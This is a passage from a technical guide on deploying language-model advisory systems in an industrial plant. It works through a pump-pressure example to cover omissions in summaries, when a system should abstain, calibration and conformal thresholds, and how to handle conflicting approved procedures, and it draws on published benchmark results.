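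Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, so a plant that wants to know the error rate for its own handover notes will have to measure it.

### Claims broader than the source

A model can also keep a finding but drop the limits on it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and abstracts. They looked for three changes:

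- a result about the people in a study becomes a claim about people in general;
- a result in the past tense becomes a claim in the present tense;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

For example, one abstract reported that a vascular procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in a particular group of patients. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for them.

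When summarizing recent medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B often added general conclusions. Depending on the model and prompt, the share of texts with a general conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among the summaries than among the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of full medical articles with expert-written summaries from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a general conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

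Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a general conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. A setting that removes most of the randomness from the output reduced the odds by 76%. The choice of model mattered too, since summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

Some of these changes are mild. People often write that coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats to report that it did not do so in a trial, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. In a shift log, though, the tense matters a great deal. Changing "P-12 held 2.6 bar" to "P-12 holds 2.6 bar" turns a description of the last few hours into a prediction that an operator may rely on overnight.

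The models in this study are from March 2025 or earlier. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found no significant difference between summaries by experts and by Claude Sonnet. Their correctness scores were almost identical (9.14 and 9.12 out of 10). The experts' summaries scored somewhat higher for completeness and usefulness, but the study had so few raters that it could easily have missed a real difference. It also didn't measure generalisation separately.

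### Why reviewers miss omissions

A plant might ask a second model to check the handover note against the log. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes to test this approach. Each pair consisted of a correct note and a copy with one fact missing, added or altered. They asked a GPT-family model to judge the notes in eight ways and measured how often it rated the flawed copy lower, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

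The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The task is harder in practice, because a reviewer has only one note and no correct copy. In a test under those conditions, the best of the designs that graded notes on a scale flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

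Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. This method still missed most of the flawed notes. One version found 24.6% of them, with false alarms on 2.7% of the correct notes, and a cheaper version found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

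Both versions had trouble when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. For P-12, this could happen if the equipment list left out P-13 but a later sentence still mentioned waiting for its bearing. A checker would find the fact, but an operator who read only the equipment list would miss it.

The judges ran on a low-compute setting with no time for reasoning, and a Gemini model did better on single notes, so these figures may not apply to every current model. Human reviewers aren't reliable either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors, planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

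### Controls, tried on the P-12 log

Since neither a second model nor a human reader can be expected to notice every gap, the layout of the summary should make gaps visible. This is how four common controls would deal with the missing 08:40 entry:

| Control | What the evening operator sees | Does it catch the omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | "Standby pump: out of service" or "Standby pump: not mentioned" | Yes, unless the model fills in something false |
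| A link from each sentence to its source | Four working links | No |
| A list of critical items, checked by code | "P-13 out of service. TI-31 in force." | Yes, if the plant's records are current |
| The log beside the summary | All six entries | Only if the operator reads them |

**Fixed fields** force the model to write something about each item. Each field needs at least three possible values, such as "available", "unavailable" and "not mentioned", so that the operator doesn't mistake missing information about P-13 for confirmation that it is available. Even if the model overlooks the 08:40 entry and writes "not mentioned", the operator knows to ask. Hospitals in Taiwan use a similar structure. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that drafts each section of a nurse's handover separately, under the headings of a standard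 format.

Giving a model a form with set fields may not be enough to prevent omissions. In one set-up, Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 a form and told it to write "not mentioned" in any field without information. The 25 notes still had 61 serious omissions. The number fell to zero over several revisions, which added rules such as "preserve quantities" and "include all important negations" and fixed the headings. However, they developed and tested these prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the result may not hold for new ones. The model may also leave out a fact that has no field on the form, such as an unusual smell near the pump.

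Linking each summary sentence to the log entry it should match helps the operator find invented details, merged records and lost qualifications. The links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. The software could also highlight every log entry that no sentence links to. In this example, it would highlight the 08:40 entry, along with the 10:05 reading if the summary linked only to the first and last pressures.

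This reverse check produces too many results in a long record. The hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues collected averaged about 580 sentences, and almost two thirds of the sentences had no connection to the summary that the patient's own doctor wrote. Their program therefore ranks the sentences first. It learned from 5,000 past admissions which kinds of sentence doctors tend to include in a summary. For a new summary $B$, it flags the set

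$$O(B)=\{\,s : s \in \text{Top}_{100} \text{ and } \text{cov}(s,B)=0\,\}.$$

$\text{Top}_{100}$ contains the 100 sentences that a doctor would be most likely to include, and $\text{cov}(s,B)=0$ means that a language model finds none of sentence $s$'s content in the summary. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. The weakness for a plant is that the program learns from what people usually include. If past handover notes seldom mentioned standby pumps, it will rank the 08:40 entry low.

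**A list of critical items** sets out what every handover must include, such as standby equipment out of service, temporary instructions in force and alarms that someone has switched off. The plant decides on the list in advance, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement or on past habits. Ordinary code reads these items from the equipment records and the document register, then prints them above the summary. It should print them even when the summary seems to cover them, because a program that only searched the summary for "P-13" would accept "start P-13 if the pressure drops further", which doesn't say whether P-13 is available.

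The list covers only what its writers thought of, and it is wrong whenever the records are. If maintenance removed the bearing but never updated the status of P-13, the code would print nothing about it, and the problem would appear only in the log.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a related approach for heart failure, in which a disease-specific list guides what the model extracts before it writes the summary. Having these summaries did not significantly reduce the time physicians needed to answer questions about a patient, although those who used them often were faster.

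**Showing the original beside the summary** is the simplest control, and someone who reads both can find any of the five errors. But people use summaries to avoid reading the original, and the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely checked sources. The control works best when the original is short. The P-12 log has only six lines, so the plant would do better to show the operator the log without a summary.

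## When the system should decline to answer

Suppose the operator asks how many minutes P-12 may run below 3.0 bar. Step 4.2 gives the limit but no grace period, TI-31 keeps the pump running but doesn't mention pressure, and no other document in the plant's files gives a time. The system should abstain, explain why, and state the next step.

Abstention can take four forms:

- **No answer:** "No approved document gives a time limit for running P-12 below 3.0 bar. Ask the duty engineer."
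- **Partial answer:** the system shows steps 4.2 and 4.5 and TI-31, and adds that none of them gives a time.
- **Clarifying question:** "Do you mean the seal-water pressure or the discharge pressure?"
- **Referral:** the system names the person who can settle the question and gives the operator the passages to take to them.

The best response to the question about minutes is a partial answer with a referral, because the operator still needs to know that P-13 can't start, and "I don't know" alone would leave that out. When someone asks for a plan instead of a fact, the system can similarly answer "verify", "hold" or "escalate".

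### Four grounds for abstaining

| Ground | Example for P-12 | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No source | No document gives a running time below 3.0 bar | State the gap and refer the operator to engineering |
| Insufficient source | The seal maker's manual allows "short periods" of low pressure | Quote the phrase and add that it gives no number |
| Uncertain reading | "Below 3.0 bar" could mean one reading or a one-minute average | Ask, or show both readings |
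| Outside the system's role | "Do I have your OK to run it for ten minutes?" | Refer the operator to the shift supervisor |

The reason for declining determines what would help. If no source covers the question, an engineer may have to write a rule. If the request is outside the system's role, more documents won't help, because the system has no authority to approve anything. Disagreement between sources, as between step 4.2 and TI-31, is a separate reason to decline and needs its own procedure.

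The design of the drone-regulation assistant covers most of these cases. Immordino and colleagues want it to ask for a missing detail, such as the drone's class marking, and explain why the detail matters. They also want it to refuse requests that fall outside its documents or its role.

It is harder to tell whether the passages in the prompt are enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question, meaning an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The passages for the P-12 question are insufficient because the answer must be a length of time and none of them gives one. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory also count as insufficient.

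Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it before the operator sees a response. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, correctly classified 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. But passages can be sufficient under this definition and still be wrong. For example, the withdrawn revision 7 is sufficient for a question about the stop limit, so a sufficiency check can't replace the document register.

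### When an answer is worth the risk

Two measures describe the trade-off between errors and unanswered questions. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{questions asked}}\qquad\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

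A system with 80% coverage and 2% selective risk answers 800 out of 1,000 questions and gets 16 of those 800 wrong. A vendor could describe the same system as "98% accurate" without mentioning the 200 questions it didn't answer.

How cautious the system should be depends on what its errors cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c_a$ the cost of abstaining, and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering then costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, so the system should answer only when

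$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1-\frac{c_a}{c_e}.$$

If the penalty is 1 for an abstention and 20 for an error, the threshold is $1-\tfrac{1}{20}=0.95$. In the example above, the penalties total 200 for the 200 abstentions and 320 for the 16 errors. Abstaining was worthwhile if the system would have got more than ten of the 200 unanswered questions wrong, because the penalty for ten errors is also 200.

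Wrong answers do more harm on some questions than on others. A wrong part number for a gasket may be only four times as harmful as an abstention, which gives a threshold of 0.75. A plant could therefore set one threshold for ordering parts and a stricter one for operating limits.

Most developers have tested their models with scoring that weighs wrong answers and abstentions very differently from safety-relevant work. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

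Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each test question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. For $t=0.95$, the penalty is 19 points. A right answer then scores 20 points more than a wrong one and one point more than an abstention, which matches the plant's costs of 20 and 1. They think basing the penalty on real harm is impractical for a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application. In a plant's acceptance test the application is known, so the penalty can be based on the plant's own costs.

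### Where the probability comes from

The cost rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers to which the system assigns 95% are right. If only 80% of them are right, the average cost of answering is $0.2 \times 20 = 4$, and a system following the rule still answers even though abstaining would cost a quarter as much.

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) did this with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted a response as an abstention if the stated confidence was at or below a threshold. Immordino and colleagues cite evidence that such self-reports often correlate poorly with correctness, and that the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens can be a better warning. For open models, Joren and colleagues used a method that takes more computation, sampling 20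 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether each one was correct.

A plant can also test calibration without asking the system for probabilities. It gives the system the same questions with targets of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 and checks whether the answers become fewer and more accurate as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. At a target of 0.95, no more than about 5% of the answers should be wrong.

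Conformal methods are statistical procedures that limit the error rate even when the probabilities are badly calibrated. One version works as follows:

1. The plant collects $n$ test questions with known answers and has the system answer each one and give it a confidence score.
2. For any threshold, let $k$ be the number of wrong answers with scores above it. The plant picks the lowest threshold for which
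$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le \alpha,$$
where $\alpha$ is the error rate it will accept, and the condition also holds for every higher threshold.
3. The system answers new questions only when the score is above that threshold.

With 499 test questions and $\alpha = 0.02$, the plant can accept at most nine wrong answers, since $(9+1)/500 = 0.02$. The chance that a new question gets a wrong answer is then at most 2%, averaged over the possible sets of test questions. This guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but a poor score raises the threshold, so the system answers fewer questions.

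The 2% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so at 80% coverage up to 2.5% of the answers could be wrong. The 2% is also an average over subjects. Out of 1,000 questions, the guarantee allows 20 expected errors, and all 20 could be about pumps running below their limits.

The method assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the test questions, which roughly means it comes from the same mix. A new revision, a new model or an unusual fault can break this assumption. If the plant collected its questions during a quiet month, they probably included few like the one about P-12, with low seal-water pressure and the standby pump under repair. The guarantee is therefore weakest for questions where an error is likely to do the most harm.

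### What earlier models did

Supplying documents can make a model less likely to abstain, even when the documents don't contain the answer. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

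The leading models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the passages did not contain enough information. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model could answer from its training alone, or used that training to fill a gap between two passages.

Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining every time the passages are insufficient, since the system would then withhold correct answers too. This is reasonable for a general assistant. In a plant, an unsupported answer counts as a hallucination even if it is correct, so withholding it matters much less.

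Training models to reason made matters worse in 2025. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that called for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. They grouped the questions into six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the model's information is out of date;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
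- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

One of their examples asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than small ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions' abstention was 24% lower on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Some invented details missing from the question and calculated with them. Others expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't abstain on the unsolvable ones.

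Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training with rewards for verifiably correct answers is responsible, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. Both explanations concern how developers trained those models, so they don't show that reasoning itself prevents abstention.

Deciding whether to answer is harder when the system has more than one document. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced flaws into texts and tested whether more than 30 models would decline to answer. On tasks with several documents, even leading models made the right decision less than half the time. Some were too confident and others too cautious. The study also found that noticing a flaw and identifying its type are separate skills, which matters because the operator needs to know why the system abstained.

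### What models do in 2026

Some of the newest models abstain far more often, even when one of the options is correct. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with it replaced by a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained in about 6% of responses and the Claude models in 36 to 49%.

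Removing the correct option raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically clear for just two of the eight models. Most of the difference between models therefore reflects how readily each one abstains in general rather than how well it detects a missing answer. An operator's question comes with passages and usually no list of options, so the rates in a plant could be quite different.

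*AgentAbstain* (2026) measured both sides of the problem for 17 models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its tasks come in pairs, one that the model should carry out and one on which it should abstain. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 65.2% | 59.4% |
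| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | 74.3% | 70.1% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 are tied on complete pairs, but Gemini is better at acting and Opus at abstaining. A plant where an error is 20 times as bad as an abstention would probably prefer Opus. Gemini 3 Flash scores highest on acting but fails more than half of the tasks that call for abstention, so a buyer who tested it only on answerable questions would overrate it.

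Scoring has started to change as well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall without documents, deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

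A wrong answer in this test cancels one right answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. With the plant's penalty of 19 instead of 1, its score would be about −28, lower than the zero earned by a program that always answered "I don't know". Documents should help a lot, but a plant's requirements are much stricter than those of a benchmark designed to discourage guessing.

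### Answering one part and leaving another

Operators often ask several questions at once, such as "What's the limit, is P-13 available, and how long have I got?" In this example, the plant's documents cover only the first two. A benchmark that gives each response a single score can't show whether a model answered those two and declined the third.

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions about topics such as immigration and university admission, and scored each part separately. He gave the model reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. The material often contained a trap, a tempting conclusion about a part it didn't cover. For P-12, the trap is the instruction TI-31. Its wording, "P-12 must keep running", suggests that P-12 may run at 2.6 bar for as long as the repair takes, but the instruction doesn't mention pressure.

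Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to state which parts it didn't cover, Claude's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. However, Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

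Most of the remaining errors were lost qualifications, like those in summaries. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". These errors occur in the covered parts, where the operator has the least reason to expect a problem.

The measured rate of added or strengthened claims depends on the judge. With Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained such a claim. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 judging the same responses, the figures were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's own labels matched Sonnet's on 22 of 30 parts, so neither judge is a firm reference. The pilot has only 30 cases, all by one person, and no plant documents.

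RAGAS, a common measure of how faithful an answer is to its sources, counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a developer who optimised for this measure would discourage correct abstention. In one check, it also gave less than full marks to all 20 responses, including five that Mohammadi considered free of error.

Ten identical runs on one day also don't establish that the system will still abstain the following week. With the randomness setting at zero, one case received the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

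### The case against frequent abstention

Abstaining takes time, and P-12 keeps running at 2.6 bar while the operator looks for an engineer. If the delay raises the penalty for abstaining from 1 to 5, the threshold for answering falls from 0.95 to 0.75, and the rule allows answers that are more likely to be wrong.

The plant can often avoid this by making abstentions more useful to the operator. When the system declines to answer, it can still show the relevant steps and give the duty engineer's number, which saves the operator a search. If this reduces the loss from abstaining from 1 to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.975. The system can then be stricter without leaving the operator worse off.

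Another objection is that operators may turn to unapproved tools. Someone who gets no answer about the minutes can ask a public chatbot on a phone, which has no access to OP-114. Suppose operators do this with a quarter of the 200 unanswered questions in the earlier example, and a fifth of the answers they get are wrong. That adds ten errors to the original 16, but the advisory system's log still shows only 16.

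Operators may also start to ignore abstentions if too many are unnecessary. In the Arctic results, ChatGPT Astra abstained in 63% of responses when the correct option was available and in about 74% when it wasn't. If one question in ten lacks a correct option, an abstention by Astra raises the probability that the correct option is missing only from 10% to just under 12%. An operator would soon learn to rephrase the question until the system answered. If each new wording had a 10% chance of producing an unsupported answer, five attempts would have a 41% chance of producing at least one, assuming the attempts are independent.

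These objections are strong against abstaining when a document contains the answer. They don't justify guessing how long P-12 may run, because no approved answer exists and a guess would hide that. A plant should therefore count needless abstentions as well as missed ones. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) counts an abstention as needless only if the model answers the same question correctly when it has good passages. This is fair because it avoids penalising a model for abstaining when it can't answer. The plant should also ask operators where they went after an abstention, since the system's log can't show this.

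### Abstention by prompt and by code

A designer can write "abstain if the evidence is insufficient" into the prompt, or use ordinary code to determine whether the user sees an answer. The prompt is easy to change and often very effective. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot tasks that called for abstention, and a defensive prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's average abstention rate from about 0.12 to 0.82. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt increased abstention without adding many needless abstentions, though they doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness.

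An explicit option to abstain also helps. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) added the choice "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to questions for AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose it when given the original data and chose it 59% of the time after the researchers removed data. That is a good result for such a small change, but the model still did not abstain in about four in ten of the cases with data removed.

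Prompting a model to abstain works much less well when the evidence is wrong than when it is missing. Setiawan gave three small models the same questions with good passages, with no useful passage, and with a passage altered to replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. They answered 41.6% when it was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the false detail. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering changed little.

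For P-12, a leftover copy of revision 7 would be such a passage. Setiawan also tried a second check, in which the model answers again without any documents and the system abstains if the two answers conflict. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. It would hardly help with P-12, because the check relies on the documents whenever the model has no confident answer from memory, as with one pump's stop limit. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

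Code can enforce some rules regardless of what the model writes:

| Ground | What code can check | What still requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No source | Whether the search returned any eligible passage | Whether a passage on the subject contains the answer |
| Insufficient source | Whether each number in the answer appears in a cited passage | Whether "short periods" covers this case |
| Uncertain reading | Whether the question names the equipment | Whether a phrase has two meanings |
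| Outside the system's role | Whether the request contains words such as "approve" | Whether a differently worded request asks for the same thing |

For the question about minutes, the search would return step 4.2, so a check for empty results wouldn't stop the answer. If the model wrote "P-12 may run for ten minutes", the check on numbers would find no "ten minutes" in the cited passage and print the abstention message instead. It would miss "P-12 may run until P-13 returns", which contains no duration to look up.

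In the drone assistant, only the prompt deals with gaps in the evidence. The code drops the passages that come after a sharp fall in similarity score, so it always keeps the top passage, even if it is irrelevant. Immordino and colleagues also explored a minimum score, which could leave no passages and let the code abstain before calling the model.

A more flexible design has a separate program decide whether to abstain. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from the answering model's confidence and a second model's rating of whether the passages were sufficient. The system abstains when the resulting score falls below a threshold, which the operator can set. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset when the system answered about 70% of questions, but it made no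 difference for a smaller model on a harder dataset.

The two approaches work best together. The prompt gets the model to explain what is missing, and the code blocks answers that fail a check. Setiawan's output format suits this because every response must have a separate field containing either "answer" or "abstain". Code can read that field and discard any answer text that accompanies an "abstain".

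The plant has to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. In the Arctic test, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions that had a correct option, while ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. A prompt that made Sol cautious enough could leave Astra answering almost no questions.

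## When approved sources conflict

Suppose the operator asks about P-12 and the search returns only documents in force. At 2.6 bar, step 4.2 of OP-114 requires the operator to stop the pump, but TI-31 requires the operator to keep it running. This is a source conflict, in which two passages seem to apply and the operator can't follow both.

Declining to answer doesn't make the situation safe. If the system returns only "the sources disagree", P-12 keeps running below its limit, and an operator who remembers step 4.2 but has never seen TI-31 may stop the pump and leave the plant without cooling. If the system picks one document and doesn't mention the other, the operator has no reason to look for it. The system has to show the conflict and refer it to someone who can resolve it, but first it has to work out whether the two passages really conflict.

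### Apparent and real conflicts

| Disagreement | Example for P-12 | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new revision | 2.5 bar in revision 7, 3.0 bar in revision 8 | Dates in the register |
| Different scope | 3.0 bar for P-12, 2.0 bar for a smaller pump | Scope in the register |
| Rule and exception | Step 4.2, and a note that exempts the first two minutes after start-up | The exception, if its condition holds |
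| General and local instruction | 3.5 bar in a company standard for all pumps, 3.0 bar in OP-114 | A written order of precedence |
| Document and live measurement | P-13 out for repair in TI-31, but running on the control panel | Someone who goes to look at P-13 |
| Document and the model's training | 3.0 bar in OP-114, 2.5 bar in many pump manuals | The document |
| Two valid instructions | Step 4.2 and TI-31 | A person with authority over both |

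When two passages seem to conflict because of a revision, scope or exception, only one of them governs the case. Code can determine which one if it has the necessary facts, such as how long ago P-12 started. A company standard and a local procedure can really conflict, but a declared rule can still decide between them. That rule has to depend on which of the two is stricter. Many organisations would let a plant be stricter than the company standard but not more lenient, so a "local beats general" rule would wrongly allow OP-114 to lower the limit from 3.5 to 3.0 bar.

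A measurement usually doesn't contradict a procedure. The reading of 2.6 bar, for example, makes step 4.2 apply. A conflict arises only when a document states a fact about the plant, as TI-31 does about P-13. The repair may have finished without anyone closing the instruction, or the panel signal may be faulty. Nobody can tell which by ranking the sources, so somebody has to check the pump.

When a document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the document takes precedence because the training isn't an approved source. The conflict may still be worth reporting. If a typist had entered the limit as 30 bar, a model trained on pump manuals might detect the error. It should quote the procedure as printed, mark the number as doubtful and notify the owner, but it shouldn't correct the limit itself.

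That leaves two valid instructions that the operator can't both obey. Each instruction has a condition and an action. Instructions $a$ and $b$ conflict in a plant state $s$ if

$$C_a(s)\;\land\;C_b(s)\;\land\;\text{no } x\in X(s) \text{ obeys both } a \text{ and } b,$$

where $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the conditions and $X(s)$ is the set of actions available in that state. Step 4.2 applies when the pressure is below 3.0 bar, and TI-31 applies while P-13 is under repair. At 3.2 bar the operator can follow both documents. The conflict exists only where the two conditions overlap, so an engineer who reviewed either document alone would probably approve it.

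The same test reveals a gap in OP-114 that would exist even without TI-31. With P-13 out of service, the operator cannot obey both step 4.2 (stop P-12) and step 4.5 (start P-13 first).

Such overlaps are common in medicine, where separate specialist societies write guidelines for patients who may have several diseases. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, analysed 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Language models translated each recommendation into a condition and an action, and people corrected the translations. A program called a logic solver then checked whether any patient could meet the conditions of two opposing recommendations at once.

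The solver found 37 pairs of opposing recommendations for exactly the same patients and 115 pairs in which one group of patients contained the other. In the remaining 2,442 pairs, or 94% of the total, the groups overlapped only partly (the paper's abstract gives 90.6%). For example, one guideline recommends the drug for diabetes with reduced kidney function, another rules it out for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure, and some patients have both. The 94% is a share of pairs, not patients, and a single warning about blood pressure can form a pair with dozens of recommendations.

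The popular precedence rule "the more specific instruction wins" works only if one instruction's condition contains the other's. Neither step 4.2 nor TI-31 is the more specific instruction, because step 4.2 is specific about the pressure and TI-31 about the standby pump.

### Why "newest wins" and "strictest wins" both fail

TI-31 took effect on 21 September and revision 8 on 1 June, so P-12 keeps running under the "newest wins" rule. This avoids an immediate loss of cooling but removes the pressure limit, so P-12 would keep running even at 0.5 bar. The answer would also change to "stop" if the head of operations reissued OP-114 on 1 October only to correct a telephone number, because OP-114 would then be the newest document.

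A "strictest wins" rule makes sense for two limits on the same scale, such as 2.5 and 3.0 bar. "Stop" and "keep running" can't be ranked that way, because step 4.2 stops P-12 to protect its seal and TI-31 keeps it running to protect the cooling. Treating "stop" as the stricter instruction would shut down P-12 while P-13 is under repair, and the plant would lose cooling. Keeping P-12 running isn't clearly safe either, since its seal could fail and put it out of service later.

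Stopping now would violate both step 4.5 and TI-31, while continuing would violate only step 4.2. Counting the instructions on each side doesn't help resolve the conflict, because the count depends on how people wrote and copied the documents, not on which damage is worse.

### What models do without a rule

Without specific instructions, models often give only one side of a disagreement. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with web search results, and expert annotators classified how the results for each question related to each other. For 161 questions, there was no conflict. For the others, the results complemented each other (115), gave conflicting opinions or research findings (115), included outdated information (62) or contained misinformation (5). Each category calls for a different response. For example, a good answer gives the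 current figure when some results are outdated, but presents both sides when research findings conflict.

The best model in the study at naming the category, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time. The table gives the share of appropriate responses from the same model with extra reasoning:

| Prompt | All questions | Conflicting opinions or findings | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 36.2% | 78.4% |
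| Model first classifies the conflict | 76.6% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Prompt contains the correct category | 89.3% | 87.9% | 90.1% |

With the ordinary prompt, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences, so most of these one-sided answers would pass a citation check. The last row is encouraging for a plant because the plant's register can supply the category for revisions and scopes, so the model doesn't have to guess it. Cattan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may classify better.

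Repetition also influences the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 500 questions, each with one to three correct answers, such as the birth years of two people named Michael Jordan. The researchers mixed in irrelevant documents and documents with a false answer. A response passed only if it included every correct answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B passed on 32.6% of the questions with all documents in one prompt. When each document went to a separate copy of the model and the copies debated the answer, the pass rate rose only to 34.4%.

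In a smaller experiment without false documents, Wang and colleagues kept one document supporting one correct answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. Performance with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model dropping the answer with less support. TI-31 is in the same position, because training slides, checklists and alarm sheets may all repeat the 3.0 bar limit, while the instruction to keep P-12 running appears on one page.

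### Measuring whether an answer admits the conflict

Ordinary measures of support miss this problem because they count a claim as supported if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare each claim in an answer with each document separately. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, their two scores are

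$$\text{CS-C}=\frac{\text{claims with both } D^+ \text{ and } D^- \text{ non-empty}}{\text{all claims}},\qquad \text{CS-R}=\text{mean of }\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}.$$

Lower CS-C and CS-R scores are better. Suppose the answer about P-12 is "The limit is 3.0 bar. P-12 must stop. P-13 is out for repair." OP-114 supports the second claim, but TI-31 contradicts it. Nothing contradicts the other two claims. CS-C is therefore 1/3 and CS-R is 1/6. If the second sentence were instead "OP-114 requires a stop, but TI-31 requires P-12 to keep running", both scores could fall to zero, because partial support counts as support.

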